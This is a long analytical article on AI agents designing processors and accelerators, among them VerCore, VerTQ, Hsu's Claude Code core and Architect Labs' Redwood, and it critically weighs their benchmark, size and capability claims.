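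Cheng and colleagues report 6.3 million Dhrystone rounds per second, 382 times the score of the 2023 chip, and call this comparable to Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from the early 2010s. The new score comes from simulation, whereas the 2023 chip was physical silicon. On the FPGA, the new processor averaged about 2.3 cycles per instruction, though a core that starts several instructions per cycle should be able to average less than one. At 2.3 cycles per instruction, the simulated score would require a clock above 4 GHz, which is not realistic at 28 nm. The simulation may have assumed faster memory than the FPGA board had.

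The team's breakdown also suggests that running instructions in parallel contributed little. The design scored 16,220 rounds per second without the memory predictor, the same as the 2023 chip, and almost 4 million with it. The register predictor added only 5%. A 1 KB buffer made the processor about 8 times faster than having no buffer, a 2 KB buffer made it 142 times faster, and a 4 KB buffer was hardly better than 2 KB. Caches produce a similar jump in speed once a small benchmark fits inside them. Most of the gain therefore looks like the benefit of giving the processor its first data cache, and a program with more data than Dhrystone would probably gain far less. The comparison with the Cortex-A53 is based on simulated results from this one tiny benchmark.

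| | QTcore-A1 | Enlightenment-1 | QiMeng-CPU-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the logic | GPT-4, guided by an engineer | Learned from examples | Learned from examples, on top of a simpler core |
| Process | 130 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
| Published gate count | 999 | Over 4 million | About 17 million |
| Estimated gate equivalents | 2,000 to 3,000 | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Stage reported | Taped out; successor fabricated | Fabricated, ran Linux | Running on an FPGA, tape-out under way |
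| Dhrystone rounds per second | Not reported | 16,000 | 6.3 million, simulated |

The published gate counts come from a table in the 2025 paper that lists all three designs, but they are not really comparable. The 999 for QTcore-A1 is the number of logic cells in a finished layout and leaves out the flip-flops. The 17 million, like the earlier four million, is too many gates for the reported area, here 0.80 mm² at 28 nm. The estimates in the row below assume typical gate areas and could easily be off by a third, but they still reduce the ratio between the largest and smallest design from 17,000 to well under 1,000. Between the two Chinese processors, the published count rose fourfold and the benchmark score almost 400-fold, apparently largely because of a few kilobytes of storage.

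### Language models and agents by 2025

Other groups had meanwhile moved from custom instruction sets to RISC-V. CyberRio used GPT-4 for the specification, the RTL and the functional tests. An abstract from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes it as one of the earliest attempts at a RISC-V CPU written from scratch by a language model. ChatCPU, a 2024 project, went further and reported a RISC-V tape-out. A standard instruction set is a harder target than QTcore's because designers cannot change the rules that prove awkward to implement, but it comes with existing compilers and tests.

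In these projects, people still carried much of the work from one stage to the next. *ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) used software agents to do this instead. A main agent writes the RTL, one helper tests the design, another runs the open-source layout program OpenLane, and a third connects the result to Caravel, a ready-made surrounding chip for small projects. The agents run the tools, read the error messages and try again. They can also search a database of problems that open-source chip designers have discussed.

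The testing agent writes its testbenches in Python instead of Verilog because language models are better at Python. This works around the weakness that Blocklove and colleagues had found two years earlier. In the example that Allam and colleagues print in full, the agent designed a 4-bit multiplier with a three-cycle pipeline. The first test failed and the agent's first repairs caused new errors, but it eventually found a timing mismatch between the pipeline stages, fixed it and produced a layout. The test covered every possible input, which was feasible because two 4-bit numbers have only 256 combinations.

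Allam and colleagues tried the system on 19 tasks, from a single flip-flop to a RISC-V core. It scored 88% on average with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, 71% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude scored 85% on the RISC-V core, which took 54 steps and cost about $7. The gaps between models were larger on some other hard tasks, such as a floating-point unit, where Claude scored 97% and GPT-4.1 scored 13%.

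Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these percentages by grading the results against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the testbench includes random inputs, and giving partial credit. They therefore do not measure how much of a circuit works. A script ran the testbenches separately, but the agents had written them, so a core could score well and still fail on an instruction that its agent never tested. Human reviewers checked and refined the grading, but a score of 85% on a RISC-V core is still much weaker evidence that the core works than booting Linux would be.

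### What the early designs lacked

QTcore-A1 had none of the features that make commercial cores difficult to design, and with 17 bytes of memory it would have gained little from them. The Chinese processors were more capable, but their version of RISC-V covers only basic integer instructions and a few special memory operations. They had to do multiplication, division and fractional arithmetic in software, as a series of simpler steps. QiMeng-CPU-v2 could start several instructions together, but only consecutive ones, so it was not an out-of-order core. All three processors had a single core, so they did not need cache coherence between cores.

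AI also contributed little outside the core. Enlightenment-1 needed a clock generator, an Ethernet controller and a memory-card controller to be useful as a computer, and the five-hour figure does not include them. People produced the layout with conventional software.

The larger gap was that each method handled only part of the design process. The language models could turn a written request into RTL but depended on people for reliable tests. The learning method could produce a core that ran Linux, but it needed a complete set of correct answers first and could not choose a microarchitecture. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan for an agent that would go from a functional specification to a physical layout. The project was still in the first of three phases, with several components working separately and the agent unfinished. In 2026, Verkor reported going from specification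 to layout with VerCore, a RISC-V CPU. According to Tom's Hardware, Verkor's agent designed it in 12 hours from a 219-word specification.

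## VerCore: a five-stage CPU core laid out in 12 hours

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, is a cloud program that runs many language-model sessions at once. The sessions mostly use a command line, a file editor and a tool for starting further sessions for subtasks. They share a memory that holds the user's requirements, notes on the code and chip-design knowledge. Verkor has not said which models it used or how the memory works. Krishna and colleagues published the VerCore results in March 2026 and believe VerCore is the first complete CPU that an autonomous agent took from specification to GDSII.

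### The request

The 219-word request contained most of the large design decisions. It specified "a simple 5-stage pipelined design, in-order, single-issue of course". The instruction set was RV32I, the basic 32-bit integer version of RISC-V, with the Zmmul extension, which adds multiplication but not division. The agent had to leave out compressed instructions (16-bit short forms that save memory) and build the registers from flip-flops.

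The caches were outside the core and would have to be designed separately. The request specified one 32-bit connection to an instruction cache and another to a data cache. The core's outputs had to be ready 20% of the way into each clock cycle, and the core could expect its inputs at 70%. That leaves a cache half a cycle to respond, or about 340 picoseconds at VerCore's final clock speed.

The core also had to average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction (CPI), aim for 1.6 GHz and score as high as possible on CoreMark. The layout was to use ASAP7 and the OpenROAD flow scripts, which are free. Verkor also supplied the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and Spike, a RISC-V simulator that served as the reference model.

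### From proposal to layout

The agent first wrote a design proposal for a pipeline with five stages: fetch, decode, execute, memory access and write-back. The proposal specifies how stages forward results to each other and when the pipeline has to wait. For example, an instruction that needs a value still being loaded from memory waits one cycle. The agent kept revising the proposal as problems came up, even after layout.

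A separate session reviewed the plan before any coding started. For the multiplier, it traced seven situations cycle by cycle, such as two multiplications in a row or a multiplication next to a branch. It found two major concerns and three minor ones but no critical problems, and approved the design.

Next, the agent wrote the Verilog and a testbench for each module, and fixed the module until it passed. It then connected the modules and built a larger testbench that ran compiled programs on the whole core and compared its register contents and memory accesses with Spike's. The programs included MD5, a checksum algorithm, and eventually CoreMark.

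In one of these comparisons, VerCore's third register write was wrong. Spike wrote hexadecimal 3224 to register 2, while VerCore wrote 300C to register 5. The agent converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and searched it with Python. The program had jumped from address 2008 to address 2020, but by the time the core recognised the jump, it had already fetched the instructions at 200C and 2010. It should have discarded both, which is called flushing the pipeline, but the flush failed and the instruction at 200C wrote its result. The agent traced the fault to the flush logic, fixed it and reran the test.

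This bug was serious but easy to catch, because almost any program with a jump would expose it within a few instructions. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many bugs the agent found in total or how much of the core's behaviour the tests covered.

Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on timing. It read the layout software's reports on the slowest paths, changed the RTL and ran the layout again. One result was a four-stage Booth-Wallace multiplier, in which Booth encoding reduces the number of partial products to add and a Wallace tree adds them in parallel. The multiplier could run at 2.57 GHz on its own, so it did not limit the core's clock speed.

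The agent also took several versions of the core to GDSII. A taken branch wasted two cycles in some versions and one in others. The one-cycle version has less time to compare the two numbers that decide the branch, but the agent found that it could still run fast enough. Verkor stopped the run after a certain number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the agent might have found further improvements in a longer run.

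### Speed and size

VerCore met timing at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target. Its area without caches is 2,809 square micrometres. Its CoreMark score of 3,261 works out to about 2.2 CoreMark/MHz at 1.48 GHz, compared with 2.7 for Halfhill's Core 2 Duo and 3.91 for the 2015 version of BOOM.

The score is calculated, because VerCore exists only as a layout and a simulation. At 3,261 rounds per second, one round takes about 454,000 clock cycles, which a simulator can handle easily. Verkor presumably simulated a few rounds and scaled the result to the layout's clock speed. That speed is only a rough estimate, since no factory makes ASAP7 chips. Verkor nevertheless describes the agent's output as "tape-out ready".

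Dividing VerCore's area by that of an ASAP7 NAND gate gives its size in gate equivalents. A tutorial from Arizona State University (2017) gives a spacing of 54 nm between transistor gates and 36 nm between the lower wires. The usual ASAP7 cells are 7.5 wire spacings high, or 0.27 micrometres. If a two-input NAND is four to six transistor-gate spacings wide, which is an assumption, it covers 0.058 to 0.087 square micrometres, and VerCore would have 32,000 to 48,000 gate equivalents.

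That range may be too high. The number 2,809 is 53 squared, so it could be the area of a square region 53 micrometres wide, including the gaps between cells. If cells filled 60% of it, as in the bus study described earlier, the count would drop to between 19,000 and 29,000.

Two other ASAP7 designs allow a rough check of VerCore's cell count. In *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026), a circuit of 851 cells takes up 96.5 square micrometres. At the same average cell size, VerCore's 2,809 square micrometres would hold about 25,000 cells. But *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* (Hsu, 2026) reports only 12,621 cells for a similar agent-designed core. Hsu's core has no multiplier, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. VerCore's true count may therefore be towards the lower end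 of the range.

A range of 20,000 to 50,000 gate equivalents covers all these possibilities. That is roughly two to four times the size of Arm's smallest Cortex-M0. At four transistors per gate, it equals 80,000 to 200,000 transistors. AMD's Venice has at least a million times as many.

VerCore is much smaller than Enlightenment-1, the Chinese chip from 2023, but needs far fewer clock cycles per instruction. Its pipeline explains part of the difference, and much of the rest is probably because its simulated cache responded to requests within the same cycle.

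### What the core lacks

| Feature | VerCore | What the request specified |
|---|---|---|
| Caches | Connections only | Caches outside the core |
| Branch prediction | Always fetches the next instruction in sequence | Nothing |
| Multiple issue | No | Single issue |
| Out-of-order execution | No | In-order execution |
| Division and floating point | No | An instruction set without them |
| Virtual memory | No | Nothing |
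| Coherence between cores | No | A single core |

Verkor asked for almost none of the features that make commercial cores hard to design, so VerCore provides no evidence about whether the agent could build the missing ones.

The request specified what an architect would normally decide first, such as the number of stages and the order of execution. The agent was mainly free to decide the details of forwarding, branches and multiplication. It used that freedom well, adding a Booth-Wallace multiplier and a one-cycle branch that the request hadn't mentioned.

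### The Linux and Celeron comparisons

Verkor calls VerCore "Linux-capable" in the title of its paper, but the paper doesn't describe an attempt to boot Linux. Verkor says the core can run a variant of uClinux in simulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. uClinux is a version of Linux for processors without virtual memory, so it cannot protect programs from one another as ordinary Linux does.

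"Linux-capable" is at best a generous description of VerCore. Even uClinux normally needs a timer that can interrupt the running program, and Linux on RISC-V also expects atomic memory operations, which read and change a value in one uninterrupted step. Neither is in the request. Verkor may have added them later or adapted the software, but it is hard to tell without a published boot log. Veryl's *Heliodor*, a page about another RISC-V core, includes such a log for unmodified Linux 7.1 running in simulation. Enlightenment-1, though slow, booted Linux as a physical chip.

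The comparison with a Celeron is more accurate, but only for CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues write that VerCore's score is about equal to the Intel Celeron SU2300's, a 1.2 GHz laptop processor that they date to mid-2011. The numbers are plausible, because Halfhill's 1.2 GHz Core 2 Duo, a close relative of the Celeron, scored 3,228. VerCore does less work per cycle but makes up for it with a faster clock, which it gets from an imitation 7 nm process.

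CoreMark hardly tests most of the features that the Celeron has and VerCore lacks, such as caches and floating-point arithmetic. The Celeron would be far ahead on programs that need them. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article expected VerCore to struggle to beat a 486 per clock cycle because VerCore has no caches. That could well be true if someone connected the core directly to slow memory, but it would do better with the fast caches that the request assumes.

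### The agent's mistakes

The agent sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software, which a computer executes line by line. Lines of Verilog describe circuits that all operate at the same time, so the number of lines has little to do with the speed of the circuit. In one case, the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines would shorten the slowest path on the chip. Krishna and colleagues attribute this confusion to the large amount of software in the models' training data. They found that it slowed the timing repairs but didn't stop the agent from producing a core that worked correctly.

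The agent also got its priorities wrong. When one version missed its timing target, the agent started dividing the pipeline into more stages, a major change, before looking for a simpler cause. Its first attempts at forwarding often created long, slow paths, a problem that an experienced designer would probably have expected but that the agent noticed only in the timing report. It recovered each time because the layout software gave it a clear number to improve, though each detour used tokens.

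The agent also needed exact targets. Without the CPI limit in the request, it sometimes produced a core that was much slower at branches and forwarding, even though the request asked for the best possible CoreMark score. With the limit, it added a cycle counter to its testbench, divided the count by the number of instructions in Spike's record, and kept working until the result met the limit.

This suggests that Verkor ran the task more than once and improved the wording of its request between runs. The 12 hours cover only the agent's final run, not the human work of finding a request that produced a good core. Verkor's later paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), describes the system used for VerCore in December 2025 as closer to "a highly skilled and inexhaustible implementer than a true designer".

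### Open RISC-V cores in the training data

Critics in the chip industry have pointed out that the models behind Design Conductor may have been trained on the source code of open RISC-V cores. Five-stage RISC-V cores are a common student project, and many are public. If the agent largely reproduced such a design, VerCore would be weak evidence that it could design something new.

In a footnote to their later paper, Krishna and colleagues dismiss the objection as "a specious point" without giving a reason, but it deserves a better answer. For instance, they were impressed that the agent "re-discovered" the critical path of the original MIPS processor, a 1980s design with five stages and a one-cycle branch penalty. That processor is the standard example in computer architecture textbooks, so the agent could easily have known the solution already.

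The debugging record counts against simple copying. An agent that had reproduced a finished core would be unlikely to have had a broken pipeline flush at the third register write, or to have needed several attempts at forwarding. More likely, the models knew the general structure of such a core well and had to work out the details. Human engineers also learn from published designs, so this prior knowledge wouldn't matter to a customer who wanted a small RISC-V core. It matters for predictions about larger chips, because companies don't publish the source code of their best processors. A fairer test is a design with no public equivalent, which Verkor attempted with the next version of its agent, which built an AI accelerator.

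### A similar core on a consumer subscription

Two months after Verkor's paper, Hsu, an independent researcher, reported a five-stage RV32I core with about the same clock speed as VerCore. Hsu used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on one desktop computer with a $200-a-month subscription. Hsu wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines for each of four runs, and the agent wrote all the RTL and tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the work, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 helped expand the pipeline specification.

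The first run produced a core that completes each instruction in one long clock cycle, and the second produced the five-stage pipeline. The agent laid out both for SkyWater's 130 nm process at 100 MHz, with no design-rule errors. In the third run, it moved the pipeline to ASAP7 without changing the RTL and on the first attempt met a clock period of 676 picoseconds, the same as VerCore's. In the last run, it aimed for 640 picoseconds and narrowly missed, reaching 1.55 GHz. The slowest path was in the forwarding logic, which had also been difficult for Verkor's agent.

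Hsu's core is simpler than VerCore, with no multiplier and a two-cycle penalty for taken branches. There is no CoreMark score to compare. The core passed 40 standard RISC-V test programs, and the agent repeated them on the netlist from the finished layout, a step Verkor doesn't report. But the direct comparison of Hsu's core with Spike covered only the number of instructions executed, whereas VerCore's testbench also compared register contents and memory accesses.

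According to Hsu, the four runs took 2 hours 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens. The real cost was probably somewhat higher. Hsu's log lists about 2,500 output tokens for the second run, but that run produced a 742-line Verilog module, which would normally take several thousand tokens on its own.

Hsu, who used 25 million tokens, also estimates that Verkor used about 10,000 times as many. The estimate relies on a sentence in Verkor's paper about an agent having to make progress over "many tens of billions of tokens". Tom's Hardware also took that figure as VerCore's consumption, but the sentence describes what Design Conductor must be able to do in general, and Verkor hasn't published a total for this run. Even 50 billion tokens would be only about 2,000 times Hsu's total.

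By spring 2026, a commercially available general coding agent could lay out a small RISC-V core at 1.5 GHz on ASAP7. The OpenROAD scripts, which both projects used, helped a good deal because they include a ready-made ASAP7 configuration for a RISC-V core, which Hsu's agent used as a template.

### Verkor's claims about larger chips

Verkor expects Design Conductor to handle much more complex processors. Krishna and colleagues write that it has no particular problem with codebases of millions of lines of Verilog. They tested it on the code of a 13-stage out-of-order processor and say it fixed functional and timing faults as well as it had in VerCore. They predict that teams using such agents will be able to tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months, instead of 18 to 36.

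The out-of-order test is the best evidence Krishna and colleagues offer, but they don't name the processor or report how many faults the agent fixed. Repairing an existing design is also easier than creating one. The processor's designers had already chosen its 13 stages and worked out how the parts should fit together, which are decisions Krishna and colleagues say their agent makes poorly. The test does suggest that an agent could be useful to a company with a large processor of its own well before the agent could design one.

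The schedule is a prediction with no calculation to support it. It requires a sixfold speed-up, so the work that the agent doesn't accelerate can take at most a sixth of the present schedule. Long simulations and human decisions could easily exceed that. Verkor proposes that teams write more of their tests at the start, so that the agent can check its work against them. VerCore required no extra work of this kind because Spike already existed.

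Verkor's caveats also make the prediction look optimistic. Tom's Hardware reports that the team expects a production-ready chip to need five to ten human experts, and that computing needs grow faster than design complexity. If they grew with the square of a core's size, for example, a core ten times as large as VerCore would need a hundred times the computing. Verkor has not published the relationship. Its next agent used about 12 times VerCore's token budget on the AI accelerator, but it ran on newer models, so comparing the two projects does not reveal the growth rate.

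The need for experts may be harder to reduce than the computing bill. Krishna and colleagues consider it "critical" that experienced architects guide the agent, and in their later paper they name human review as the main bottleneck. The saving in labour is also smaller than the comparison with teams of hundreds implies, because VerCore is such a small core. A chip designer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article estimated that the same job, up to layout, would take one or two people.

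## VerTQ and Redwood: AI accelerators built by agents

In May 2026, two months after publishing VerCore, Verkor presented Design Conductor 2.0, a second version of its agent, which had designed an AI accelerator called VerTQ in about 80 hours. VerTQ is at least several hundred times the size of VerCore. In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, a more complete accelerator that runs small language models on an FPGA. Neither company had manufactured its chip when it described the design.

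### What VerTQ computes

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each layer of the model, every token gets several keys and values, each a list of 128 numbers in Qwen3-4B, the small Alibaba model that Verkor used. To process a new token, the model compares a further list, the query, with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to mix their values. This operation is called attention. Apart from a constant scale factor, it works out to:

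output = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

Here q is the query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. Keys and values don't change once calculated, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. In Qwen3-4B, this cache takes 144 KB per token at 16 bits per number. A text of 32,000 tokens needs almost 5 GB, and the processor has to read the whole cache to produce each new token.

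TurboQuant, a compression method that Google publicised in March 2026, shrinks the cache. It applies a random rotation to each list, which spreads the information evenly over the 128 numbers, and then rounds each number to one of a few standard levels. Verkor chose eight levels, so each number takes 3 bits. Keys get one extra bit per number, because rounding alone would bias their comparison with the query. If each key also needs two 16-bit scale factors and each value needs one, a key-value pair shrinks from 4,096 bits to 944, which matches the 4.3-fold compression that Krishna and colleagues report.

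VerTQ sits between a processor and its memory, compresses new keys and values, and calculates attention without decompressing the old ones. Because the compressed keys use only eight standard values, VerTQ can add up the query numbers that are paired with the same standard value and multiply each of the eight sums once, whereas an ordinary comparison takes 128 multiplications. This probably explains its reported 16-fold reduction in multiplications.

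The attention formula seems to require every score q·k before any weight is final. VerTQ avoids storing them all by using FlashAttention, a method that keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (l) and the weighted sum of the values (o). For each new score s, it updates them as follows:

m′ = max(m, s)

l′ = l · exp(m − m′) + exp(s − m′)

o′ = o · exp(m − m′) + exp(s − m′) · v

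After the last key, the output is o divided by l. VerTQ's pipeline for these calculations is 240 clock cycles long, compared with VerCore's five stages. At 125 MHz, a result appears about 2 microseconds after its inputs enter.

### The request and the resulting design

Verkor gave the agent much more freedom than it had with VerCore, asking it to consider how to structure the block and what its interfaces should be. Verkor still specified the FPGA, a 125 MHz clock, the number formats and a simulated connection to vLLM, a program that runs language models. It also supplied the TurboQuant publications and an existing software version, which served as a reference model.

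The agent used this freedom to make architectural decisions. Signals between the target FPGA's four dies are slow, so the agent planned the design to minimise crossings. It also wrote its own library of floating-point circuits because the FPGA's built-in ones were too slow. When Verkor changed the timing target after the first version, the agent restructured large parts of the design to meet it.

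Krishna and colleagues know of no other TurboQuant hardware, so the objection that the agent had seen a finished design in training is weaker for VerTQ than for VerCore. The objection still partly applies, because FlashAttention and floating-point circuits both have a large public literature.

The request also made the task easier by including the instruction "don't implement any error handling logic" and allowing the agent to ignore invalid numbers and overflows. The agent could also treat extremely small numbers as zero, which simplifies floating-point circuits. A commercial accelerator such as AMD's MI455X, by contrast, has to detect faulty memory and keep running. VerTQ also has no memory controller, and the host processor runs every part of the model except attention.

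The smallest version of VerTQ has one attention decoder, the unit that compares a query with the cache, and uses 500,619 LUTs. The eight-decoder version has 5,129 floating-point units and uses about 1.9 million LUTs. Krishna and colleagues estimate its area at 5.7 mm² in TSMC's 16 nm process, but report no layout for that process. With typical gate sizes, that area would hold very roughly 20 to 35 million gate equivalents, or 80 to 140 million transistors. The MI455X has at least 2,000 times as many transistors.

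VerTQ has been simulated and laid out for an FPGA, but there is no evidence yet that it has run on one. The 125 MHz figure comes from AMD's layout software, which the agent was asked to run on VerTQ alone, without the circuits that would connect it to a real board. The request left the physical FPGA for later. The eight-decoder version also appears too big for the target FPGA, which has 1.728 million LUTs. The published layout fills three of the FPGA's four dies, or at most 1.3 million LUTs, so it presumably shows a smaller version.

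### Testing with 64 tokens

The agent tested each module against Python models and then simulated the whole design with data captured from Qwen3-4B. The largest test covered all 36 layers, but with a context of only 64 tokens, or about 50 English words. Krishna and colleagues blame the short context on a shortage of simulation servers and suggest that better equipment would allow 32,000 tokens.

The difference matters because VerTQ is meant to handle long contexts. The running sums l and o pick up a small rounding error with each key, and little error can accumulate over 64 keys. A fault in addressing a large cache could also go unnoticed.

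Rounding made even the short tests hard to interpret. VerCore's results had to match its reference model's exactly, so any difference was a bug. VerTQ uses 16-bit arithmetic except where it needs 32-bit, so its results always differ slightly from the reference. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to its cause, and most were acceptable losses of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues warn that some inputs may cause larger losses, but they don't report whether the AI model's answers got worse.

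One discrepancy was a real bug. The exponents in FlashAttention are never positive, so the agent had built a fast circuit for that range, which approximated the exponential with a polynomial. In some cases the error was too large. The agent replaced the polynomial with a longer one, the first six terms of the Taylor series:

exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120

Krishna and colleagues say the circuit evaluates this by Horner's method, which nests the multiplications to save work. Elsewhere they cite the same unit as an example of innovation and say they believe its factoring is novel. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because Horner's method is about two centuries old and its steps have to run one after another.

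### Token use and the "80x" claim

The tokens the agent used on VerTQ cost 12 times as much as those its predecessor used on VerCore. Verification and timing closure accounted for the largest shares. Much of the verification cost came from the rounding discrepancies, and timing was difficult because wide bundles of data have to travel the whole length of the pipeline.

Krishna and colleagues describe three other designs from the same system. The running times below follow from VerCore's 12 hours.

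| Design | Size | Tokens (VerCore = 1) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 0.0028 mm² in ASAP7 | 1 | 12 hours |
| Network switch with added feature | 14,236 LUTs | 0.8 | About 4 hours |
| Floating-point adder | 437 LUTs | 2.1 | 9 hours |
| Encryption core | 0.11 mm² in ASAP7 | 4 | 48 hours |
| VerTQ, eight decoders | 1.9 million LUTs | 12 | 80 hours |

The adder took more than twice as many tokens as a whole CPU core, though it is tiny. Verkor had asked for an 800 MHz clock, which is very fast for an FPGA, and the agent reached 896 MHz by trying many combinations of layout settings. It also ran 918,000 test cases. Token use evidently depends much more on how hard a circuit is to test and speed up than on its size.

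That makes it hard to interpret the claim that Design Conductor 2.0 handles "80x larger tasks", a figure Krishna and colleagues never define. VerTQ took 6.7 times as long as VerCore, used 12 times the tokens, and has at least 400 times the gates. None of these ratios is close to 80. The product of 6.7 and 12 is about 80, which may be a coincidence. If that is the source of the figure, multiplying them counts the same work twice, because a longer run normally uses more tokens.

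The new agent also kept some of its predecessor's habits. It sometimes proposed complicated RTL changes where a small change to a layout script would have been enough, and it set clock targets too high. When asked how many floating-point units a design had, it could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code before giving an answer it already had.

### Adding a feature to a network switch

Most chip companies spend more time extending old designs than starting new ones. Verkor tested this kind of work on a switch from Corundum, an open-source networking project. A switch forwards each data packet it receives to the right output, and Verkor wanted this one to add up numbers as well.

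The feature is useful when many accelerators train one model together. Each calculates its own corrections to the model, and then all of them need the sum. If a switch adds the packets as they pass through, the accelerators don't have to exchange them all. NVIDIA sells networking hardware that does this. Verkor's switch collects four packets of up to 512 numbers, adds them and sends the result to all four outputs.

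The agent had to fit this into existing code without disturbing ordinary traffic. It extended the tests and simulated about 23,000 packets, including awkward mixtures of the two kinds. Krishna and colleagues say the switch could add numbers as fast as they arrived. The request also required the new version to match the old one's clock speed, but they don't give either speed.

People did most of the design work in this test. The request was far more detailed than the one for VerTQ, specifying the number of adders, where to attach them, how to buffer the packets and which traffic should wait. The test therefore shows that the agent could navigate someone else's code and carry out a plan. An engineer with a similar change to make might well find this result more useful than VerTQ.

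### Redwood

Architect Labs, a company in Palo Alto, California, designed Redwood for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. According to *Redwood*, the company's paper on the chip, the AI system did everything below that level in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs (mathematical demonstrations that a circuit meets a stated rule), firmware and kernels (small programs that run on the accelerator).

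The architects seem to have stayed involved during those two weeks. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, which includes a Chinese translation of the paper, mentions architectural changes along the way and reports that the system turned each one into new, tested hardware within 48 hours. It also places the first run of a language model in the third week. The published two-week figure probably excludes the time spent writing the original specification.

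Redwood is a rectangular grid of identical tiles. Each tile has a matrix engine for multiplication, a vector engine for operations on lists of numbers, 512 KB of memory and a very small RISC-V core that starts tasks. Circuits at the edges of the grid move data in and out, and a network connects the tiles. Architect Labs' announcement gives no transistor count, area or number of tiles. At six transistors per bit, however, the memory in a single tile would take about 25 million transistors, over 100 times as many as VerCore has.

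Architect Labs calls the design "production-worthy" and says the first version it moved from simulation to an FPGA contained no bugs. It also says its tests reached over 95% code and functional coverage in every block. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercised, and functional coverage is the share of listed situations they reached. The same AI system wrote the RTL and the test environments, so it could have misunderstood the specification in the same way in both. Running a language model correctly is good evidence that the main functions work, but undiscovered bugs could remain.

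凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, includes comments from two outside academics. Hao Zheng of the University of Central Florida calls the speed impressive but notes that other companies also use AI to accelerate chip design. Matthew Guthaus of the University of California, Santa Cruz, warns that AI can make stupid mistakes and needs close supervision. Ebrahim Hussain, the chief executive of Architect Labs, replies that the company's system checks its own work.

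Architect Labs also had a Qwen model running on Redwood look for ways to improve the accelerator, and it found several in the timing and the kernels. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, though suggesting a faster kernel falls far short of designing the next chip. In *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) considers it much narrower than what people usually mean by the term.

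*openTPU*, an open-source GitHub project by FeSens, describes another accelerator "developed by AI", which runs Qwen3 on an FPGA card.

### Measured speed and the 8 nm projection

Architect Labs measured a small version, Redwood Nano, on one of AMD's Versal FPGAs at 250 MHz. It generated 12.1 tokens per second with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. According to Darth Sahara, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer module for robots, generated 28 tokens per second at 1,020 MHz. The Jetson was therefore more than twice as fast in the only direct measurement. But an FPGA's performance doesn't represent a finished chip's well, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the design.

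The headline comparison uses projected figures for Redwood. Architect Labs expects the chip to reach 49 tokens per second at 1.335 W in Samsung's 8 nm process, the same generation used for the Jetson, which reaches 28 tokens per second at 2.59 W. Redwood would then be 1.75 times as fast, with 3.4 times the performance per watt. Announcing that it "outperforms" the Jetson was premature. Jon Peddie, a graphics-chip analyst, writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the project "remains a prototype and a projection".

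Multiplying 12.1 by 1,020 and dividing by 250 gives the projected speed of 49.4, so Architect Labs apparently assumed that Redwood would run at the Jetson's clock speed and that its performance would rise in exact proportion to clock speed. The clock speed is plausible for an 8 nm chip, but a layout would be needed to confirm it.

Proportional scaling also requires enough memory bandwidth. The accelerator has to read nearly all the model's parameters to generate each token, so 49 tokens per second requires about 29 GB/s at one byte per parameter, or 59 GB/s at two. The Jetson's memory is fast enough for either, since NVIDIA lists 102 GB/s for the current version. But reading that much data could use about a watt, so Redwood's 1.335 W probably leaves out the memory chips. The Jetson figure must be partial too, because the module's lowest standard power setting is 7 W. The advantage for a complete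 device could be much smaller than 3.4 times.

The Jetson may also have been able to run faster. At two bytes per parameter, its memory could deliver the whole model about 85 times per second, enough for about 85 tokens per second, or three times the measured 28. Small models rarely reach this limit, but better software or settings might narrow the difference. Apex Compute, another start-up with an accelerator on an FPGA, reports 15.6 tokens per second on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and says this is more than twice as fast as a Jetson Orin Nano, which puts its Jetson below 8. Even after adjusting for Gemma's larger size, Architect Labs' Jetson was about twice as fast as Apex's, so these comparisons depend a good deal on how each company set up the Jetson.

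The projection may never be tested directly. Architect Labs plans to manufacture Redwood at TSMC, not Samsung, and in August had set no date. Buntz (2026) reports in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that NVIDIA has announced a successor for the first half of 2027. NVIDIA promises twice the inference performance of the current Jetson Orin Nano Super. If that doubling held for Qwen3-0.6B and the measured Jetson was a Super, as its clock speed suggests, the successor would generate about 56 tokens per second, more than Redwood's projected 49.

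### Why accelerators grow more easily than CPUs

An accelerator can become large by repeating a unit that already works. Krishna and colleagues estimate VerTQ's 16 nm area at 2 mm² with one decoder, 5.7 mm² with eight and 18 mm² with 32. These figures fit a fixed area of about 1.5 mm² plus about 0.5 mm² per decoder. Going from eight decoders to 32 would roughly triple the area without requiring the agent to design a new decoder.

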